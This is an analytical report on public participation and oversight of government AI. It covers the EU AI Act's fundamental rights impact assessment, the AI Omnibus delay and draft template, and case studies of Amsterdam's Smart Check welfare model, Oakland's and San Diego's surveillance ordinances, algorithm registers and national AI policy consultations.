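The analysis describes three main faults in the assessment. Deployers must list risks, but no explicit rule requires them to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. Civil society organisations have no "direct, legally-binding way to contribute". And the exceptions for police and migration authorities hide the results where, in the coalition's view, the dangers to rights are greatest. The signatories also objected that providers may now decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, a change they blamed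 on intense lobbying by industry.

Amnesty International and its partners were probably too harsh in writing that public interest organisations cannot lodge complaints with the national authorities. Article 85 of the Act lets "any natural or legal person", which includes an association, complain if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the rules. But the Act gives such groups no express right to represent the people affected. This matters because EDRi had expected outside groups to challenge bad deployments, and a group that has seen only a summary will often struggle to show what went wrong.

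Others made similar criticisms later. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, criticized the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". In April 2025 the European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), asked that stakeholders take part throughout the assessment. At least 15 of these institutions have a formal role under Article 77 of the Act, which gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about high-risk systems. They can act for the public to some extent, but usually after a system is in use.

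### The AI Omnibus

The duties in Article 27 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus to simplify the Act, and the institutions reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Public bodies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

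The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the delay should allow time for technical standards and support measures. The Council of the EU's text adds that late standards and late national enforcement structures had made compliance "heavier than expected".

The lack of standards mainly affects providers, who use them to show that a system meets the technical requirements. A city doesn't need a standard to work out whom its fraud model might harm, but it did need the template, and the AI Office published a draft only in November 2026. While the August deadline still stood, *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint on a participatory version of the assessment, had pointed out that no template existed. The Commission's lateness with the template is therefore a fair reason for some delay to Article 27, though not obviously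 for one of sixteen months.

In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi urged lawmakers to reject the agreement. It argued that if the EU reopens a law before its safeguards apply, companies will treat implementation as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". It also criticised the weak evidence, the lack of a proper impact assessment and the failure to consult public interest groups. The Council's text refers to "consultations of stakeholders" that showed a need for change. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Commission had invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings and left out civil society. If so, the choice of participants may explain why the stakeholders asked for lighter duties.

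For some systems, the delay may last beyond the new date of 2 December 2027. ECNL warns that systems placed on the market before then escape the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, which gives providers a reason to release systems early. The 2024 Act limited this exemption for the public sector by requiring systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if unmodified. Still, a city that buys its fraud model in autumn 2027 might not have to meet the requirements for almost three years.

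The Omnibus also changed the database. A provider that decides a system in a listed area is not high-risk must still register that decision, because the Parliament and the governments rejected the Commission's proposal to abolish this duty. But they shortened the entry to reduce costs. According to ECNL, it no longer has to include the provider's justification or the countries where the system is available or in use. A claimants' group could still find out that a provider had exempted a benefits system, but not why, or whether the group's own country was affected.

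Article 27 survived, although some companies had wanted to remove it. The main change is that deployers may refer to their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this "greater allowances". ECNL is fairly relaxed about the change, since its own guide recommended cross-references, but it stresses that deployers must still assess the impact on fundamental rights. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), which ECNL co-wrote, puts more emphasis on the risk that deployers will use the option as a shortcut and look only at data protection.

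The worry has some support. In a May 2026 note quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero finds that, in practice, data protection assessments cover other rights only to a limited extent. The cross-reference could still help consultation slightly, because the GDPR's qualified duty to seek people's views is stronger than the "could" in recital 96. A city that has asked claimants about its use of their data could reuse their answers in its fundamental rights assessment.

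### The draft template

The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026, together with a draft explanatory notice on who must carry out an assessment, when, and how the deployer's duties relate to the provider's. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites public comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

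The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), whose six parts do not include consultation. The AI Office cannot impose a duty that lawmakers deleted, but it could cite recital 96 to justify asking deployers whom they consulted and what they changed as a result. A city that had consulted nobody would then have to tell the market surveillance authority. ENNHRI had also asked the Commission to consult widely on the template itself, and the public comment period partly meets that request. For the practical trial, the AI Office is seeking only deployers, who will apply the template to their own systems.

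The Act gives civil society one regular channel to the Commission, an Advisory Forum that also includes companies and researchers. ECNL noted in May 2026 that the Forum did not yet exist. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum held its second meeting on the day the template came out and elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. The Forum advises on how to apply the law and does not review individual deployments.

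*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives researchers who apply for EU funding a method for the same kind of assessment. It is not official EU guidance, according to its legal notice. It has a short section on the role of participation, which none of the six parts of Article 27 covers, but Mantelero sees the assessment mainly as a job for specialists. In the 2024 article, Mantelero called it "necessarily an expert-based assessment", and took the same position when advising on the template's design at a meeting in Vienna that October, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025).

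An expert is better placed than most claimants to judge whether a risk amounts to a breach of the law, but under the note's method, as Rijo describes it, assessors also rate how serious a harm would be and how hard it would be to repair. Someone who has lived on housing benefit may know better than a lawyer how quickly one missed payment leads to rent arrears. An assessment led by experts can include such people as witnesses, and recital 96's reference to involving stakeholders to collect information seems to cover this.

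In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI. Article 19 asks member countries to seek to ensure public discussion and consultation on important questions about AI, "as appropriate". CECU points out that the accompanying assessment method, HUDERIA, includes stakeholder engagement, but the method is not binding.

### EDRi's demands and the law in force

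The table compares EDRi's main demands with the Act as the Omnibus amended it. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027.

| EDRi's demand | In the law? | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Consult affected people before deployment | Omitted | Recital 96 says deployers "could" involve them |
| Democratic oversight of procurement and deployment | Omitted, with one exception | Police need a national law before using live facial recognition |
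| Impact assessment before deployment | In part | High-risk systems only, and few private deployers |
| No deployment without adequate measures against harm | Omitted | Deployers describe what they will do if harm occurs |
| Publish the assessment | In part | Public authorities publish a summary, but police, migration and border authorities do not |
| Register all public-sector uses of AI | In part | High-risk uses only, with a closed section |
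| Publish reasons for using AI and evidence that it works | In part | Providers document performance, but public bodies need not show that they need the system |
| Tell people about decisions made with AI and explain them | In part | Mainly high-risk systems, with exceptions |
| Ban unacceptable uses | In part | Bans with exceptions, several of them for police and migration authorities |
| Seats for civil society on a European AI Board | In part | Governments sit on the Board, and civil society advises through the Forum |

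## What happened where governments consulted or published registers

The AI Act lets deployers decide whether to consult anyone, so most of the evidence comes from governments that consulted under their own rules. None of them ran a controlled comparison. A city that sets up a claimants' council or a privacy commission may already be more cautious than its neighbours, and might have dropped a bad system without one.

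### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, covers the project through to its end. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

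The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The council could advise the city without being asked, but it could not block anything.

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform hosted by the city, the council also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

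The developers removed age and some other variables, but the city went ahead with Smart Check. It told the elected city council, which was supposed to oversee the system, only in March 2023. That was shortly before the pilot and well over a year after claimants had heard about Smart Check. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, complained that the councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

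In the first tests, in May 2022, the city found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. But when the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals also fared worse than others. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

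Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, apparently because of its bias. He later told councillors that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been "very difficult to justify". The city also says it stopped the pilot because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty.

Poor performance probably mattered less. The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold of 0.56. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it uses published counts of correct and incorrect flags, although the city ran the tests that produced them and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.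 But if officials believed the model worked better and stopped it anyway, performance can hardly have been the reason.

The Participation Council's objection did not stop the project either, since the city continued for another 20 months, but it may have had some indirect influence. Groot Wassink said that parties would "rightly" have criticised him for continuing, and an alderman who has been warned in writing is easier to criticise. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, had also called for an end to Smart Check a few weeks before the decision, and his influence can't be separated from the council's.

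The council turned out to be right about the risk of discrimination. If the city had listened in March 2022, it would have saved part of the roughly €500,000 it spent on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It would also have given up the chance to save the €2.4 million a year that officials had projected. The process was still unfair after the city dropped the model, because it went back to caseworkers, who according to its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

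Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefit system. The council's members may still have been fairly typical of claimants. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. The researchers found that even a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change people's fundamental rejection of AI in these decisions.

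Smart Check is also relevant to the dispute over secrecy because the city was much more open than the Dutch State, which refused to show judges the SyRI indicators. The city explained the model's data and parameters to the Participation Council, and later gave journalists several versions of the model. The pilot lasted only a few months, so it is unknown whether applicants would have learned to game the model.

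In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The municipality said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, and promised a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until then it would consult organisations that represent claimants. The municipality did not mention Smart Check in its explanation, but a body that the city can abolish at its discretion is in a weak position to oppose the city.

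### Oakland and the vote on police technology

Surveillance ordinances in some American cities require the police to publish what a technology does and how they will use it, and the elected city council must approve the technology before the police acquire it. The ordinances also cover many technologies that are not AI, such as ordinary cameras and drones, but they come closer than anything in the AI Act to the democratic oversight of procurement that EDRi asked for in 2020.

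Oakland, California, has one of the most developed systems. Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance* traces it to a campaign against a city-wide surveillance centre, whose expansion the council eventually rejected. In 2016 the council created a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, including privacy advocates, technologists and lawyers. Since 2018, any city agency that wants a surveillance technology has had to explain it to the commission in writing. The commission also reviews technologies already in use. It can recommend that the city continue, change or end their use, but the council decides (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, April 2026 agenda).

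In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million police contract with Flock Safety. The plan covered 290 cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and links to privately owned cameras. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants or people who had come to California for abortions.

More than 100 people signed up to speak when an Oakland council committee considered the plate-reader contract in November. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reports that the vast majority opposed it and that the committee tied 2–2. A month later, after hearing another 145 speakers, the full council approved the contract 7–1. According to Local News Matters, councillors first added safeguards against sharing data with agencies outside California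 and required five independent audits in two years. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, helped write these amendments and then voted yes.

The commission lost the vote, but the plan had tighter conditions by the end of the process. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the commission and how much to the crowd at the hearings.

The speakers at the hearings were not a representative sample of Oakland, since not everyone can spend three hours at a council meeting. Most of those who spoke in November opposed the cameras, but business owners and some immigrants supported them as protection against crime. The councillors had at least been elected by the whole city, and they could weigh the objections against a shortage of police officers.

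The fear of federal access had some basis. Draft July minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) record that a regional law enforcement centre ran 374 searches of Oakland's Flock data between October 2024 and November 2025, 226 of them related to ATF, the federal firearms agency. The police noticed suspicious searches in an internal audit, and the city revoked the centre's access. The centre had met the city's standards when it first got access in 2024, so checking it in advance was not enough.

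Councillors also depend on what the police tell them. In a lawsuit described in Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025), a campaign group alleges that the police misled the council by claiming that only one company could supply gunshot detection when they knew of others. If the group is right, a public vote can rest on false information unless someone outside the police has the time and expertise to check it.

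### How often councils refuse

Outright refusals are rare. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet urging Portland, Oregon, to adopt the model, reports one permanent rejection across seven Californian cities and counties, and no order to stop using existing equipment. One of the seven, Santa Clara County, had written policies for more than 130 types of technology. Councils sent several proposals back and usually adopted them after several amendments. The fact sheet is advocacy meant to reassure officials, and stressing how rarely councils refuse serves that aim.

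Counting refusals understates the effect of oversight if police withdraw a request or never make one. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group Restore the Fourth, gives two examples from Massachusetts. Police in Somerville withdrew requests for plate readers and video analysis software after councillors objected. In Cambridge, the prospect of an ordinance ended a planned partnership between the police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company.

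Some ordinances have little effect because nobody applies them. Fidler (2020) examined 14 American localities in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* and found that seven were actively overseeing surveillance and four were not. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what was happening in Nashville. The inactive places tended to be smaller, and their police may not have bought anything that needed review. Oakland was among the three with the fullest implementation, so it is a more favourable case than most.

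*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) offers an explanation for why participation so often changes details rather than decisions. Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents about Oakland's ordinance, a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County and Detroit's Project Green Light surveillance programme. They argue that agencies record participation as attendance counts and coded comments, which leaves no way to register a demand not to deploy. In Detroit, the process was fully documented but changed nothing. Oakland was a partial exception. Because Pandey and Saxena chose the cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, their study can't show how common it is. But the argument fits Amsterdam well, where the developers could act on a complaint about the age variable but had no procedure for handling a request to stop.

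### San Diego and the cost of reviewing everything

San Diego's council passed a similar law, the TRUST ordinance, in 2022. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) traces it to anger over streetlight cameras whose use the city had not disclosed. New surveillance technology must go to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board and then to the city council before the police can use it.

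The city also had to review the technologies it already owned, originally within a year. According to StateScoop, the mayor's office counted more than 300, and the council extended the deadline to September 2026. Times of San Diego reports that the list ranged from drones to internet search engines. By early 2024 only one item, a network of police cameras and plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months.

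In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to amend the law. KPBS (2024) reports that more than a dozen residents and privacy advocates came to the meeting to object. The amendments removed several things from the board's review, including security cameras at public facilities, a police database and the work of city staff on federal task forces, according to Courthouse News.

City officials blamed the wording of the law for the delays. Advocates quoted by The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) blamed the city, which had not produced a definitive list of its technologies and had left a seat on the board vacant for a long time. Both explanations are plausible. The law was too broad because it required the same review for search engines as for drones, and the long vacancy suggests that the city was not committed to making the review work.

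San Francisco has had similar trouble. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that the city had approved 53 policies by August 2024. Another 31 technologies that the city was using when the ordinance passed in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 belonged to the police. The city had assigned one full-time employee to administer the law, which required the same approval for a device that anonymously counts park visitors as for a drone capable of facial recognition.

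The auditors preferred the approach of nearby San Jose, where only high-risk uses go to the city council and the privacy team has four full-time employees and one part-time employee. Their preference supports limiting the heaviest duties to high-risk systems, as EDRi's later drafts did. San Francisco's legislators rejected the recommendation to amend the ordinance.

San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff exempted 26 and 22 technologies respectively by writing letters in which they argued that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. The auditors suggested keeping sensitive details confidential while still requiring policies and reports, much like the compromise that the SyRI judgment left open. Published reports were not always useful either. In its annual report on its drones, the fire department wrote only that staff had used the technology "according to policy".

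In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that loosened the rules on police surveillance technology. It lets the police try out a new technology for a year before submitting a policy, and keep using it until the legislators decide. So giving the public a say over police technology may lead to less oversight.

### Public registers

Publishing a register is less demanding for a government than holding a consultation, because officials only have to describe the systems they use. The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, and British government departments publish similar records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In both countries, the public body that uses a system writes the entry about it.

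*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, doesn't mention that the city stopped the pilot over possible discrimination, or that the Participation Council had objected. It details the types of data, the human checks and the assessments that the city carried out, and it correctly lists the system as out of use. But it still describes the model as better than staff at picking applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot.

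The timing also limited the entry's usefulness. The city submitted it in spring 2023, after years of work on the model and shortly before testing it on applicants. A claimant who found the entry then could have complained, but a year later than the Participation Council.

Outsiders who wanted to examine Dutch algorithms closely have used freedom of information law. Lighthouse Reports used it to get Smart Check's code and documents, and in 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked ten municipalities for all the impact assessments and bias analyses of their algorithms (Bits of Freedom, 2025). Such groups can still use a register to find out what to ask for. The EU database, with its short summaries, will probably be useful in a similar way. These examples involve journalists and campaigners, though, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary claimants ever look at a register.

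### National consultations on AI policy

Governments also consult the public about AI policy in general. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations in *Lost in Translation*. The United States asked about AI models with openly available weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Colombia asked about a roadmap for adopting AI, and Australia asked about responsible AI. Anyone could respond, but none of the three governments promised to act on the answers.

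| Country | Time to respond | Written responses | Largest group | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 weeks, 2024 | 326 | Individuals (74%) | Published a report without showing how comments had affected it |
| Colombia | 9 days, 2024 | 73 | Academia (58%) | Published the final roadmap 6 days later, with the same structure |
| Australia | 2 months, 2023 | 510 | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Published a reply and set up a temporary expert group |

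Very few people took part anywhere, and Aaronson and Moreno blame poor publicity. Colombia did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The American notice contained 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments really changed policy in response. That seems fair for the United States and Colombia, although the Colombian ministry told them that it had used relevant contributions. It is rather harsh on Australia, which explained what it had heard and linked some of its plans to particular submissions. They also relied mostly on what governments published, so they would miss a comment that changed an official's mind if no published document reflected it.

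These exercises are weak evidence about EDRi's proposal, because they concerned national policy rather than a particular deployment. Someone on housing benefit has little reason to answer 52 questions about model weights, but may have a lot to say about a model that scores their own application. Australia's consultation overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to respond.
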